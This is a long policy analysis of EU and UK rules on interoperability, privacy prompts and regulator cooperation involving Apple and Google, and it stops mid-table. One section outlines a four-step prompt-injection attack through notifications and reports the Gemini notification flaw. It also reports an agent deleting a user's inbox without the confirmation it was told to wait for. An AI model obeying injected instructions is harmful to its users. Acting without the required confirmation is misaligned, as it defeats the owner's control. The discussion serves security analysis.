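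Apple objected that companies could obtain unencrypted notifications and details of the Wi-Fi networks a phone has used, and named Meta as a particular concern, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says New EU Interoperability Rules 'Bad for Our Products'*. The objection about notifications has some merit. A messaging service may encrypt a message all the way to the recipient's phone, but the phone has to decrypt it to display it. Under measures that the European Commission drew up for Apple, the phone would then pass the full content to apps such as the one that controls a rival's watch. The watch's owner may agree to this without the consent of the friends who message her.

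A list of Wi-Fi networks can also reveal where someone works or which clinic she visits. But Apple mixed these objections with commercial ones. It complained about giving new features to competitors for free and said it had assigned up to 500 engineers to DMA compliance.

The Commission answered that it was implementing the law. In its decision, it said Apple could not choose which companies benefited from Article 6(7), because legislators had rejected such case-by-case assessments. This addresses favouritism but not the privacy of the notifications. A better answer would be for the phone to encrypt each notification for the watch, so that the watch's maker can't read it on the way.

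Apple has also delayed features in the EU. In June 2024 it held back its Apple Intelligence AI features and a feature for controlling an iPhone from a Mac, saying that the DMA could force it to weaken security. Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones in spring 2025. Live translation through AirPods arrived in December 2025, about three months late. Apple had said its engineers needed time to prevent other companies from accessing people's conversations.

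The delays hurt users, but they are weak evidence that the duties are dangerous. Apple chose to delay, and a company fighting a law has a reason to let its customers feel the law's effects. One would also expect the translation delay if engineers really needed a few months to build a safe interface.

On 8 July 2026 the General Court dismissed Apple's challenge to its designation as a gatekeeper for the App Store and iOS, the iPhone's operating system. Apple had also argued that Article 6(7), which sets out the interoperability duty, was unlawful. The judges refused to consider this argument because the article was not the legal basis for the designation (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Apple’s actions regarding its designation as a gatekeeper*, 2026). They therefore left open whether the duty is valid.

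Apple has a separate case pending against the Commission's interoperability specification decision, according to *How Apple’s attack on interoperability failed* by the FSFE, a charity that promotes free software. The FSFE has intervened against Apple in both cases. It says developers still face delays, uncertainty and refusals when they ask Apple for access.

### Rival assistants on Android

According to the European Commission, Google may require companies to meet privacy, security and integrity standards before they can use five of the 11 features in the July 2026 Android decision. The other six are open to any app if the user agrees.

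| Android feature | What a rival could do with it | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button | Open its assistant on top of another app | Any app |
| Always-on voice activation | Respond to its own spoken command | Any app |
| Ambient data | Use live input from the microphone, camera and screen | Any app |
| Google's on-device AI models | Summarise text without an internet connection | Any app |
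| Its own on-device AI models | Run its model on the phone's hardware | Any app |
| Background running | Finish a task while the screen is off | Any app |
| Central access to apps' data | Search data that several apps have chosen to share | Certified services |
| Context-aware intelligence | Suggest a restaurant during a chat | Certified services |
| Structured integration | Tell a messaging app to send a message | Certified services |
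| Screen automation | Order groceries by operating a supermarket's app | Certified services |
| System integration | Turn off Bluetooth | Certified services |

Structured integration should be easier to secure than screen automation. With structured integration, an app's developer offers a fixed list of actions, such as sending a message, and can leave out dangerous ones. With screen automation, an assistant operates the app in a separate virtual window, much as a person would. It can use apps whose developers have done nothing to support it, but it could also press buttons that the developers meant only for people.

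Google and independent certifiers will assess whether assistants meet the standards. Google has to publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must start accepting applications. Each assessment can take up to four weeks. Google must open the features by 1 August 2027, but it has another year to let several assistants listen for different commands at once.

Certification gives Google a lot of influence over its competitors. Google approves the outside certifiers, can revoke certificates and chooses the body that hears appeals. The criteria are also vague. An assistant needs "advanced reasoning capabilities" and must be "adequately hardened" against the main risks of AI agents, but the decision sets no pass mark. Advanced reasoning also has little to do with security. A simple assistant that follows a fixed script might be safer than a clever one, although it could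 apply through a separate process for other services.

In its Apple decision, the Commission said that a gatekeeper could not decide who was trustworthy enough for access. Sixteen months later, it departed from that position and let Google set standards for security and privacy as well as integrity. According to Wolters Kluwer, the most likely explanation is that the Commission considers AI agents more dangerous than connected devices.

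That would be a sensible reason, because headphones do a few predictable things, while an AI agent chooses its next step and can choose badly. But the wording of Article 6(7) is the same for both. If security and privacy can justify certification on Android, Apple may reasonably ask why they could not justify similar checks before a company receives iPhone notifications.

The Commission added certification after its April draft, which would have forbidden Google to limit access based on an app's purpose. Apple wrote its response before this change, so Apple's complaint that Google would be unable to vet anyone no longer applies to the five restricted features, though it still has some merit for the other six.

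### Google's objections

In their August 2026 article, Google's Kleidermacher and Liderman object to the exceptions to certification, and they are right to worry about ambient data. The Commission restricts context-aware intelligence, which includes reading the screen, but an app that fails certification can still ask to see the screen as ambient data. The Commission replies that users must be told about this access and consent to it under the same conditions that apply to Google's own services.

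Asking for consent is weak protection against scammers, because someone who believes she is talking to her bank may approve whatever the caller tells her to. The bypass that lets users give an uncertified app control of the screen has the same weakness, but it also protects small developers from unfair refusals by Google. A one-day wait before the bypass takes effect would preserve that benefit and make it harder for scammers to rush people.

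Their complaint about outside certifiers is less convincing. They say an assistant could gain access through one "without any oversight by Google", but this is hard to reconcile with Google's powers over certifiers and certificates. Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has a consistent body of evidence that the assistant's practices could cause severe and immediate harm.

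That wording fits a dishonest developer better than an honest one whose assistant has a newly discovered flaw. Google should be able to suspend both quickly, as long as someone else reviews the decision soon afterwards.

Twelve outside security specialists signed the article. Several work for laboratories that test and certify products, so they know the subject well but might also gain business from a certification scheme. Some of the harshest comments that Kleidermacher and Liderman quote were about the April draft, which did not yet include the certification that the Commission later added.

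### Hidden instructions

Certification can't make an assistant immune to prompt injection. An attack on a phone could work as follows:

1. An attacker sends the owner a message that contains instructions for her assistant.
2. She asks the assistant to read out her notifications.
3. The assistant mistakes the attacker's instructions for hers.
4. It uses its access to other apps to carry them out.

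The OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind that the security company SafeBreach found in Google's own assistant, Gemini. WhatsApp, Slack or SMS messages could manipulate Gemini when it read notifications. According to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*, an attacker could have impersonated a trusted contact, triggered connected tools or planted false information in Gemini's long-term memory. Google fixed the problem on its servers, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

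The flaw supports Google's warning about the danger. But it also undermines the idea that an assistant is safe because the same company makes the phone's operating system. A rival with a good security team might fix a similar flaw just as quickly, while a small company might take weeks.

Apple cites a March 2026 study in which researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University tested 13 leading models. Instructions hidden in ordinary emails, documents and code worked against all of them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that developers may never properly solve this problem.

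Agents can also do damage without an attacker. In February 2026 an agent called OpenClaw deleted a Meta director's email inbox, although she had told it to wait for her confirmation. She had chosen to use the agent, so a consent screen would not have helped.

Certifiers should test how much harm an assistant can do after it goes wrong. The phone itself could require the owner's fingerprint before any payment, hide one-time codes from assistants and let people undo deletions. Certifiers could also set a maximum success rate for attacks. If an assistant resisted 3,000 varied attacks in a row, its failure rate against attacks of that kind would probably be below 0.1%. Attackers will invent new methods, so certifiers would have to repeat the test.

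Apple proposes a different design, in which a rival assistant would send requests to a trusted agent built into the operating system, and the agent would check them and carry them out. If someone asked a rival assistant for her flight number, the assistant would receive the number without seeing the rest of her email. This is a good way to limit the data each company gets. However, the gatekeeper's agent would see every request and could favor the gatekeeper's own assistant, so outsiders would need to test whether it treated rivals equally.

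According to Digital Policy Alert, Google asked the General Court on 28 September 2026 to annul all or part of the Android decision (Case T-639/26). The case does not by itself suspend Google's deadlines. If Google won only against the rules on ambient data or the bypass, most of the interoperability duty could remain in force.

### Malware and outside app stores

Security studies have measured the risk of outside app stores better than the risk of deep access. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2021) examined security records from 12 million Android devices over four months in 2019. Google Play accounted for 87% of installations and 67% of unwanted ones, which included malware and aggressive advertising software. Alternative stores accounted for 5.7% of installations but more than 10% of unwanted ones. Per installation, they delivered roughly twice as many unwanted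 apps as Google Play.

Google reported a much larger difference in August 2025, saying it had found over 50 times more malware in apps people downloaded from the internet than in apps on Google Play. But that comparison covers files from places such as websites and messaging apps, so it is weak evidence about the risk from an outside store that checks what it sells.

Neither result transfers easily to European iPhones, which have accepted outside app stores since March 2024. Apple still checks apps for malware and other serious problems before these stores can distribute them, a process it calls notarisation. The Commission is investigating whether Apple's rules for outside distribution comply with Article 6(4). If the Commission makes Apple weaken these checks, the Android results will become more relevant.

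There is much less evidence about deep access. Apple's account of the dangers gives no infection rates for European iPhones before and after Apple opened them. The fraud statistics in Google's article cover scams in general, so they don't show how many result from interoperability. The European Commission says its Android measures contain "robust safeguards", but offers no test results to support this. Neither side has shown how much danger the duty adds. Google has not yet had to open the Android features, so nobody can measure the effect on ordinary users.

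### What Japan's law could show

Japan's Mobile Software Competition Act has applied in full since 18 December 2025. Like the DMA, it requires Apple and Google to allow other app stores and to give competitors comparable access to their operating systems' functions. Its exceptions are broader than the integrity defence in Article 6(7) of the DMA, because they expressly cover cybersecurity, users' privacy and the protection of young people. A company can rely on them only if it would be difficult to achieve the same aim in a less restrictive way.

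This avoids the awkward distinction between damage to a phone and harm to its owner. It could also make refusals easier to justify, so its effect depends on how strictly Japan's competition authority enforces the condition. Researchers could compare how often Apple and Google refuse similar requests in Japan and the EU, and how many security incidents follow when they agree.

Infection rates would be harder to compare, because criminals target countries and languages differently, so it would be better to compare changes in those rates. Researchers could record how often attackers compromise phones in the EU and elsewhere now, then see whether the EU rate rises faster after August 2027.

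Such a study would have to be large. Suppose attackers normally compromise one phone in 10,000 each year, and a rival assistant doubles that risk. If researchers followed 100,000 phones with each assistant for a year, they would expect about 10 compromised phones in one group and 20 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. With a million phones in each group, they would expect about 100 and 200, a difference that would be hard to attribute to chance.

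Researchers should also record whether each compromised phone had a certified assistant, an uncertified app using ambient data, or an app that had bypassed certification. If most incidents involved apps that had bypassed certification, the Commission could restrict the bypass without closing Android to certified rivals.

Google will have much of this information, but it is suing to overturn the decision. Google must report regularly to the Commission, though Wolters Kluwer notes that most of those reports will become public only if the Commission asks for a non-confidential version. The Commission could require Google to include incident counts in its reports and to let independent researchers check them.

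## When a privacy change also hurts rivals

Apple and Google usually cite privacy when an authority tells them to open their systems. Each has also voluntarily planned a privacy change that competitors said would cost them money. Apple's App Tracking Transparency, introduced in 2021, limits how apps on iPhones and iPads track people for advertising. Google's Privacy Sandbox would have limited similar tracking on websites in its Chrome browser. Apple has kept its change but redesigned it for Europe, while Google has abandoned most of its plan.

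### The advertising identifier and Apple's prompt

Every iPhone has an Identifier for Advertisers, a code that apps from different companies can read. Suppose a shoe shop's app and a news app both send the code to the same advertising company. That company knows the person who looked at running shoes is now reading the news, and can show her an advertisement for them. It can also tell the shop whether she bought the shoes after seeing the advertisement.

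Since April 2021, Apple has required apps to ask permission before tracking users. Its prompt shows a warning hand and two buttons, "Allow" and "Ask App Not to Track". An app that requests the advertising identifier gets only zeros until the user agrees, according to Rijo (2026), in *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one*. This protects users even from developers who ignore privacy law. German privacy regulators saw the feature as good policy partly because some app publishers don't fully comply, according to PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026).

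Apple doesn't show this prompt for its own advertising. It selects advertisements using data from its own services, without the identifier or other companies' data. At first it didn't ask users for consent, and the French privacy regulator, the CNIL, fined it for this. Apple later added a separate prompt for its own personalised advertising. The writer Nick Heer, quoted in *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (Tsai, 2026), noticed that the button to refuse is at the top in the prompt for other companies' apps and at the bottom in Apple's own.

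Apple also has a commercial reason to discourage advertising in other companies' apps. It often takes a commission when people pay for an app, but generally gets nothing from the app's advertising. If publishers earned less from advertising and charged users instead, Apple could earn more in commissions.

### What the European authorities decided

In March 2025, the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, fined Apple €150 million for its conduct between April 2021 and July 2023. In *Targeted advertising*, the authority accepted that Apple may protect users more than the law requires and did not object to the aim of Apple's prompt, but it found the method neither necessary nor proportionate.

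The main problem was that agreeing to Apple's prompt didn't count as valid consent under French privacy law, so publishers had to show a second request. Users therefore had to agree twice to allow tracking, while one refusal was enough to prevent it. If 60% of people would agree to each request, and their two answers were independent, only 36% would agree to both. In practice, someone who has agreed once is probably more likely to agree again, so the loss would be smaller.

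The CNIL told the competition authority that a few small changes would let Apple's prompt collect valid consent without weakening users' protection. Under EU law, a privacy justification fails if a milder measure was available, and the CNIL's advice is strong evidence that one was. It is particularly persuasive because the CNIL's job is to protect privacy, not advertising revenue. Apple has appealed. In April 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal refused to exclude the advertising associations that had complained, but it has yet to rule on the merits, according to *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*.

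Italy's competition authority also fined Apple €98.6 million in December 2025 because developers had to ask for consent twice. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition Authority imposed EUR 98.6 million fine against Apple*, the authority found that Apple had imposed this requirement unilaterally, that it was disproportionate, and that it harmed Apple's commercial partners. Ferrari and Hirst (2025), in *Apple fined €98m in Italy for abusive app-tracking rules*, report that the authority also faulted the tools Apple provides for measuring whether ads work, and ordered Apple to end the practices immediately. Apple said it would appeal.

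Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, negotiated a set of promises from Apple and in August 2026 made them legally binding for seven years, with an independent trustee to monitor them. It imposed no fine and did not find that Apple had broken the law. It objected to the double request and the difference in wording, which in its preliminary view steered people towards refusing other companies' requests and accepting Apple's. Like its French counterpart, it did not object to the prompt itself.

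The authority had reached only a preliminary view, which Apple rejected. But *Apple must amend ATTF rules* (2026), a press release from ZAW, the German advertising federation and one of the complainants, says the authority found that Apple's design had infringed German and European law. The difference matters to companies seeking damages, because a formal finding would make their claims much easier to prove.

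In October 2026, Poland's competition authority also ordered Apple to make changes. According to Warsaw Business Journal's *UOKiK intervenes in Apple’s App Tracking Transparency policy* (2026), the authority found that other publishers faced extra consent steps that Apple avoided for its own advertisements. Apple has two months to comply.

### The new prompt

Apple announced a redesigned prompt in September. From version 27.2 of its iPhone and iPad software, the new prompt will be the only one available to apps distributed in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Romania, while developers in other EU countries can choose to use it. Apple has kept the feature in the EU, although it warned in October 2025 that it might have to withdraw it entirely, according to MacRumors' *Apple Warns App Tracking Transparency Could Be Disabled in Europe* (2025).

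Apple's prompt will no longer show the warning hand or use the word "track". Apps will instead ask to "link" a person's activity with data from other companies, and the second button will be "Reject". Under the German commitments, publishers get up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data, up from Apple's previous standard of one or two sentences.

Publishers in Germany can also combine Apple's request with the one that privacy law requires, so that a single answer covers both. If they keep the two separate, they can mention in Apple's prompt that the user has already agreed to the legally required request, but then they may not show Apple's prompt to anyone who refused that request.

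These changes should fix the double request. Removing the word "tracking" is harder to defend. When the CNIL described a small change that would keep users' protection intact, it said Apple would still mention tracking. "Link your activity" is more precise, but people in a hurry may not realise what it means. Heer, however, thinks the new screen is mostly an improvement because it explains more of the process.

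Apps throughout the EU will also be able to ask again a year after a user refuses. If one in ten of the people still refusing gave in each year, about 41% of the original refusers would have agreed after five years, perhaps without changing their minds about advertising. Users can block all such requests in their phone's settings.

Andreas Mundt, the Bundeskartellamt's president, said the authority wanted people to make a free and informed choice and was not trying to raise consent rates. Publishers will have to accept whatever people choose.

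### What Apple's prompt changed

Most people refuse when apps ask. PPC Land reports that between 11% and 15% agreed in the period after launch. By the first quarter of 2026, the industry average was 38%, up from 35% a year earlier, according to the measurement company Adjust. The early and recent figures come from different sources, so they don't prove a steady rise. The rate also depends on which users each source counts. If half of all users have switched off requests and 38% of the rest agree, only 19% of all users have agreed.

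Even by the highest of these figures, most users no longer share the identifier, which is a gain in privacy. But the figures don't measure how much tracking has stopped. Two companies can still match their records on someone who gives both the same email address, or make a reasonable guess at a match from her internet address and phone settings. These substitutes probably work less well, since the Bundeskartellamt found that no other method was as suitable as Apple's identifier for exchanging data between companies.

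The largest companies have the least need to replace the identifier. An advertising company quoted in the French decision said that Meta and Google could track what people did after seeing an advertisement without it. Smaller publishers rely on data from other companies, and the French authority concluded that Apple's prompt had hurt them most.

The size of their losses is much less certain. The associations that complained in Germany argued that Apple's rules had reduced advertising revenue, putting their business models at risk, according to PPC Land. But the associations represent companies that want Apple to change those rules.

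Reinhold Kesler tested whether Apple's change led publishers to charge for their apps. He followed apps in Apple's App Store over four years and compared them with a control group on Google Play. The change raised the chance that an app charged an upfront price by 0.071 percentage points, or about seven apps in every 10,000. So there is little sign that it pushed publishers into charging for downloads. Publishers may still have lost advertising income but kept their apps free because they thought nobody would pay for them.

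Researchers could get better evidence by testing the new prompt against the old one. In Spain, for example, a developer can choose between the two versions, so it could show each to a random half of its users. Researchers could then compare how many people agree to each version, and ask them afterwards what they thought they had agreed to. If more people agreed to the new version but fewer understood it, the redesign would have reduced privacy.

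### Google's plan for Chrome

Websites track people with cookies, small pieces of information that a site stores in a visitor's browser and reads on the next visit. A third-party cookie comes from a company other than the one whose site the person is visiting. An advertising company with ads on 1,000 websites can set a cookie through one of them and recognise the same browser on the others. Most of Google's competitors in website advertising depend on third-party cookies.

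Google planned to remove third-party cookies from Chrome and have the browser do some of their work. Its Privacy Sandbox included three main tools for advertisers:

- With Topics, Chrome would work out a person's general interests from the websites she visited and share a few of them with advertisers.
- With Protected Audience, a shop could ask Chrome to remember that someone had looked at its boots. When she later opened a news site, Chrome would run the auction for the advertising space on her own device.
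- With Attribution Reporting, Chrome would tell advertisers whether people who saw an advertisement went on to buy something, while limiting what they learned about each person.

Advertising companies would then have found it harder to compile a list of the websites someone had visited. But they would also have depended on tools designed by their largest competitor.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated and had three main concerns, which it summarises in the decision that closed the case (CMA, 2025). Google could stop competitors from tracking users while continuing to track them itself. It could also favour its own advertising business by moving important functions into Chrome, where outsiders couldn't examine them. And it might deny Chrome's users a proper choice about how advertisers used their data.

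In February 2022 the CMA accepted binding commitments from Google. Google could continue with its plan to remove third-party cookies, but it had to consult other companies, involve the CMA and the UK's privacy regulator in the design, and not discriminate against competitors. Once it removed the cookies, it would also have to limit how its own advertising businesses used data.

The commitments had some effect on the design. According to the CMA's *Google’s Privacy Sandbox commitments* (2023), Google changed a proposal that would have let related websites share data, after hearing that it might disadvantage smaller companies. Google also had to publish reports on the effects of reducing the information that Chrome gives websites about a visitor's browser and device.

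### The 2024 tests

The CMA and Google designed a large experiment to measure what advertisers and publishers would lose, and companies ran tests in the first half of 2024. Google randomly assigned Chrome browsers to groups. A control group with 1% of Chrome's traffic represented the existing system. In a group with 0.75%, Google blocked third-party cookies but provided the new tools. In a group with 0.25%, it blocked both. In another 7.5%, the cookies still worked, but companies in the test agreed to bid as though they didn't.

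The CMA's *Testing of Google’s Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) concludes that publishers earned about 30% less for each advertisement shown without third-party cookies, even with the new tools. A news site that normally earns £2 for every thousand advertisements would therefore earn about £1.40. Google's own results show how much the tools helped:

| Change compared with the control group | No cookies, but with the new tools | Neither cookies nor tools |
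|---|---|---|
| Publisher revenue per advertisement, Google Ad Manager | −27% | about −40% |
| Publisher revenue per advertisement, AdSense | −15% | about −18% |
| Advertisers' spending, Display & Video 360 | −14% | about −24% |
| Advertisers' spending, Google Ads | −11% | about −21% |

The tools were useful but didn't come close to replacing cookies. Companies that specialise in showing people products they have already viewed appeared to suffer most.

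The test may exaggerate the losses because advertisers could move money from browsers without cookies to the vast majority that still had them, which they couldn't do if Google removed cookies for everyone. Many companies had also not yet adopted the tools, and Google was still improving them. However, Google left some traffic that the tools could not yet handle out of its main results, and the figures were worse for several groups when it included that traffic.

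The tests give some support to the worry that Google would gain an advantage. Google's search advertising was less affected than advertising on other companies' websites, though YouTube's losses were within the range for outside advertising companies. In the group without cookies, Google Ad Manager sold about 9% more advertisements than in the control group. Google's buying tools bought more, while outside buyers using its system bought fewer. The CMA gave these last results little weight because few competitors had started using the new tools when Google ran its test.

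### Google's reversal

In July 2024 Google decided to keep third-party cookies but ask all Chrome users whether they wanted to restrict them. This plan would have been closer to Apple's, and its effect could have depended heavily on how Google worded the prompt. The CMA still had competition concerns. In April 2025 Google dropped the prompt.

Google then asked the CMA to release it from its commitments. All 15 organisations that responded to the CMA's consultation objected. Several feared that Google would change its mind again once nobody was supervising it, and some pointed out that Google had said little about the future in its announcements.

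The CMA released Google from its commitments on 17 October 2025 anyway. It reasoned that its concerns had all depended on the plan to remove cookies, and that it could open a new case if Google revived the plan. This is reasonable, but a new case would take time. The original case began partly because Google's early announcements had already unsettled the market.

The same day, Google said it would retire several parts of the Privacy Sandbox, including Topics, Protected Audience and Attribution Reporting. Fewer than 20% of websites had adopted Protected Audience auctions. Google also dropped a feature that would have hidden users' internet addresses from trackers in Chrome's private browsing mode. Movement for an Open Web, the group behind the original complaint, called the outcome a victory for the open web, according to MediaPost's *Google 'Released' From CMA Privacy Sandbox Commitments*.

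### Who ended up better off

| | App Tracking Transparency | Privacy Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Users' privacy | Most people who see the prompt withhold the identifier | Third-party cookies still work in Chrome |
| Competitors | Lost data from 2021, and get a more neutral prompt about five years later | Kept their data, but spent money preparing for a change that never came |
| The platform's own advertising | Kept a separate prompt, with wording that now has to be more neutral | Never became subject to the promised limits on data use |
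| When authorities intervened | After the change took effect | Before the change took effect |

Apple's users ended up with more privacy than before 2021, while Chrome's users ended up with about as much as they started with. Google's competitors did better than Apple's because they could still use third-party cookies.

The timing of each intervention probably explains part of the difference. In March 2021 the French authority refused to suspend Apple's prompt before its launch, so users got the protection while the case continued. In the UK, Google had to satisfy the CMA before it could remove cookies. However, the CMA alone is not to blame for the lost privacy, because it never ordered Google to keep cookies, and losses of about 30% for publishers would have made removing cookies controversial even without an investigation.

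An authority that objects to a privacy change should try to preserve its privacy benefit. The French and German authorities did this by accepting Apple's restriction and challenging its design. This was easier with Apple than with Google, because Apple could fix much of the problem by rewriting a prompt, while Google had to invent a substitute for cookies that worked nearly as well.

### A rule that also binds the platform

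Apple's rule requires any company to ask users before combining its data with another company's. Apple could say that it already follows this rule, since it doesn't combine data in this way, but it can learn a lot about people from its own app store and many other services, while a publisher with one recipe app can't. The rule also favors larger companies more generally, because a company with ten apps can combine their data without asking, while ten companies with one app each would need permission from every user.

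Privacy is still a reason to treat data held by other companies differently, because each additional company that holds a person's data adds to the risk of a leak. Someone who trusts Apple with her purchase history also has not agreed to share it with an advertising company she has never heard of.

A fairer rule would require consent for personalised advertising wherever the data come from, and make every company ask in the same neutral way. Suppose personalised advertisements earn €4 per thousand views and others earn €2. If 70% of people agree to Apple's prompt and 38% agree to a publisher's, Apple earns an average of €3.40 and the publisher €2.76. If both use the same prompt and 50% of people agree to each, both earn €3. Apple would probably keep some advantage, because it knows more about the people who agree and can choose better advertisements for them.

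The UK commitments went further because Google promised to limit its use of its own data as well as not to discriminate. This would have been a useful test of whether equal treatment can protect both privacy and competition, but the limits were to start only when Google removed third-party cookies.

The German commitments make the two prompts more alike, mainly by making the one for other companies less discouraging. The changes to Apple's own prompt are minor clarifications that don't alter its effect, according to a report that Rijo cites. Apple could also have made the prompts equal by putting the warning hand and the refusal button at the top of its own prompt. That would have protected privacy more, but it would have steered people towards refusing, and the Bundeskartellamt wanted a prompt that didn't steer them either way.

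## Who decides when competition, privacy and safety rules collide

The French competition authority could criticise Apple's tracking prompt with some confidence because the privacy regulator, the CNIL, had advised it on privacy. Other authorities often have to decide without such advice, or receive advice they are free to ignore.

Legislatures usually give each authority one main job. Critics blame a competition authority when a market stays closed, and they blame a privacy regulator when records leak, so each has a reason to underrate the other's concern. A company that must obey both can use one authority's rules to resist the other's orders. Google argues that privacy law forbids it to share search data in the form the European Commission requires. Facebook cited its FTC privacy order when it shut out researchers studying its advertising.

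The laws often don't specify which rule takes priority. Wünschelbaum, in *Without Prejudice to What?*, points out that the EU's recent laws on platforms, data and AI all apply "without prejudice" to its privacy law, the GDPR. That phrase prevents them from overriding the GDPR, as later and more specific laws normally would, but it doesn't explain how a company can follow both the GDPR and a newer law when they cover the same data.

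### *Meta v. Bundeskartellamt*

In 2019 Germany's Bundeskartellamt ordered Facebook to stop combining users' Facebook data with data from Instagram, WhatsApp and outside websites unless the users agreed. It reasoned that Facebook's terms broke the GDPR and that Facebook had abused its dominance by imposing them. The company, now called Meta, objected that only privacy regulators could decide whether it had broken privacy law.

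The EU's Court of Justice ruled against Meta on this point in July 2023. A competition authority may find a GDPR violation if it needs to do so to establish an abuse. However, it has a "duty of sincere cooperation" with privacy regulators, as FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency, records. The duty works as follows:

1. The competition authority checks whether a privacy regulator or court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. It may not contradict such a ruling, though it can draw its own conclusions under competition law.
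2. If it is unsure what the ruling means, or a privacy regulator is already examining the conduct, it must consult that regulator. It must also consult if nobody has ruled yet and it suspects a violation.
3. The privacy regulator has to answer within a reasonable time.
4. If the regulator doesn't object or doesn't answer in time, the competition authority may continue.

The last step, which Pinsent Masons quotes from the judgment, prevents a privacy regulator from blocking a case by not responding. But the Court didn't define a reasonable time or set out a procedure for resolving objections. Parona (2024) describes procedures for cooperation between the authorities as missing. In this case the Bundeskartellamt had contacted the German and Irish regulators, and they had not objected. The dispute ended in October 2024, when Meta withdrew its appeal after giving users more control over how it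 combined their data.

The judgment concerned a national authority, but *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, a commentary in the journal European Papers, argues that the same reasoning could apply to the European Commission. How far the duty covers remedies is less clear. The Bundeskartellamt was deciding whether a company had broken privacy law. An authority planning a data-sharing order must decide whether its own order would put people's privacy at risk, and the judgment doesn't directly address that.

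### Guidelines, groups and forums

The European Commission and the European Data Protection Board have tried to settle some conflicts in advance. In September 2024 they began work on joint guidelines about how the DMA and the GDPR interact, and they published a draft in October 2025. The Commission's *Public consultation joint guidelines interplay between DMA and GDPR* (2025) says each body keeps its own powers.

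Over 100 organisations and individuals responded, and they broadly supported joint guidelines and closer coordination, according to The Brussels Times' *EU evaluates public feedback on merging digital markets, GDPR enforcement*. In May 2026 a Commission spokesperson expected the final version by the end of the year, as Agence Europe's *European Commission to publish guidelines on relationship between DMA and GDPR* (2026) reports. No final version seems to have appeared by early December, so the Commission relied on a draft for part of its July decision about Google's search data. Even the final guidelines won't bind the judges who hear Google's challenge to that decision.

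The DMA also created a high-level group, in which European networks of competition, privacy, consumer, telecoms and media regulators advise the Commission. The group can recommend a consistent approach but can't order anyone to follow it. The DMA's list of members includes neither the EU's cybersecurity agency nor a body responsible for AI safety.

The UK relies mainly on regular contact between regulators. Its competition, privacy, communications and financial regulators belong to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which plans joint work but has no power over its members. In a joint statement in May 2021, the competition regulator (CMA) and the privacy regulator (ICO) said they could overcome tensions between their aims case by case. They then worked together on Google's Privacy Sandbox. The ICO had influence because Google had made binding promises to involve it, which the forum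 could not have required.

In the United States, the FTC enforces both antitrust and consumer privacy law. It can weigh the two internally, but outsiders may never learn how. The Justice Department brought the Google search case, so the FTC gave its views in a friend-of-the-court brief in May 2025. It supported the proposal to make Google share data and, drawing on its experience with privacy orders, argued that the privacy safeguards were adequate.

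The judge was free to ignore that advice. The brief was useful because it came from an agency that knows how companies break privacy promises. But it was a weaker check than an independent regulator's opinion would have been, because one part of the federal government was supporting another's case.

### The Board's letter about Google's search data

The best public record of a privacy regulator advising on a competition remedy is a letter from the European Data Protection Board to the Commission. On 16 April 2026, the Commission asked the Board for comments on its draft measures for Google. The Board's chair replied on 5 May with 33 numbered comments (Talus, 2026).

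The Board accepted that the DMA requires Google to anonymise data about the people who type queries, but not about everyone they search for. It also accepted that contracts can supplement technical anonymisation in this case, because a binding Commission decision imposes them. The Commission's design depends on both points. The Board insisted, however, that technical measures still provide robust protection and that the overall risk of re-identification be insignificant in practice.

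The Board had several requests. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, compares some of them with the final decision, and the accounts by Wolters Kluwer and in PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026) fill in other details:

| What the Board raised | The July decision |
|---|---|
| State that technical measures play a "prominent role" | Uses that phrase |
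| Delete the times of searches | Keeps only the date |
| Limit device types to three | Allows mobile, desktop and tablet |
| Clarify whether rivals may train AI models on the data | Bans training general-purpose models, but allows search models after a privacy test |
| Add noise (small random errors) to click data | Does not appear in published accounts of the decision |

Google must sort the time people spend on a result into broad bands. This hides the exact times, but an attacker could still recognise someone from an unusual combination of clicks. The Board had called the click data "highly unique".

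The matches don't prove that the letter caused the changes. Google and many other companies and organisations also criticised the draft, and the Commission credits Google's comments for some revisions. The Board had also discussed anonymisation with the Commission three times before the draft appeared. Talus notes that the Commission had already strengthened some measures after its early exchanges with the Board, so the Board's influence was probably greater than the table suggests.

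The letter also gives Google and its rivals little legal certainty. The Board said it was not giving a general endorsement, partly because it had limited time and information. National privacy regulators keep their powers over Google and every recipient. A search company could therefore follow the Commission's decision exactly and still face a GDPR investigation.

Peter Craddock, a data lawyer in Brussels, called the letter "a careful yet awkward attempt to comfort the Commission", Rijo reports. He thinks the letter conflicts with the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which the Board opened for comment on 8 July. Those guidelines seem stricter about whose data a company must anonymise and which measures are enough. Craddock also thinks the Board is adding words to the DMA by limiting the duty to anonymise to data about the people who type the queries. MediaLaws' *Search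 data privacy and the limits of heuristics* similarly argues that the DMA takes its concept of personal data from the GDPR, so the two laws must be read together.

The Board has a partial answer. Its letter, which came two months before the guidelines, warned that the measures might not be sufficient in other cases. A contract that the Commission dictates and auditors check is also more reliable than one that two companies write for themselves. That explains why contracts might count for more here, but not why the people named in a query should fall outside the anonymisation duty. For that, the Board relies on its reading of the DMA.

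The Board seems to have published the letter on its website only in September, two months after the decision, which made the criticism worse. Google had complained that the Commission refused to share the minutes of its meetings with the Board. Earlier publication would have let Google and its critics argue over the Board's advice while the Commission could still change the measures.

### The missing voice for AI safety

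The Board was at least invited to comment, but no competition law appears to give an AI safety body a similar right, even when a remedy would open access to a hazardous model.

| Body | Where it sits | Power over AI developers | Place in a competition case |
|---|---|---|---|
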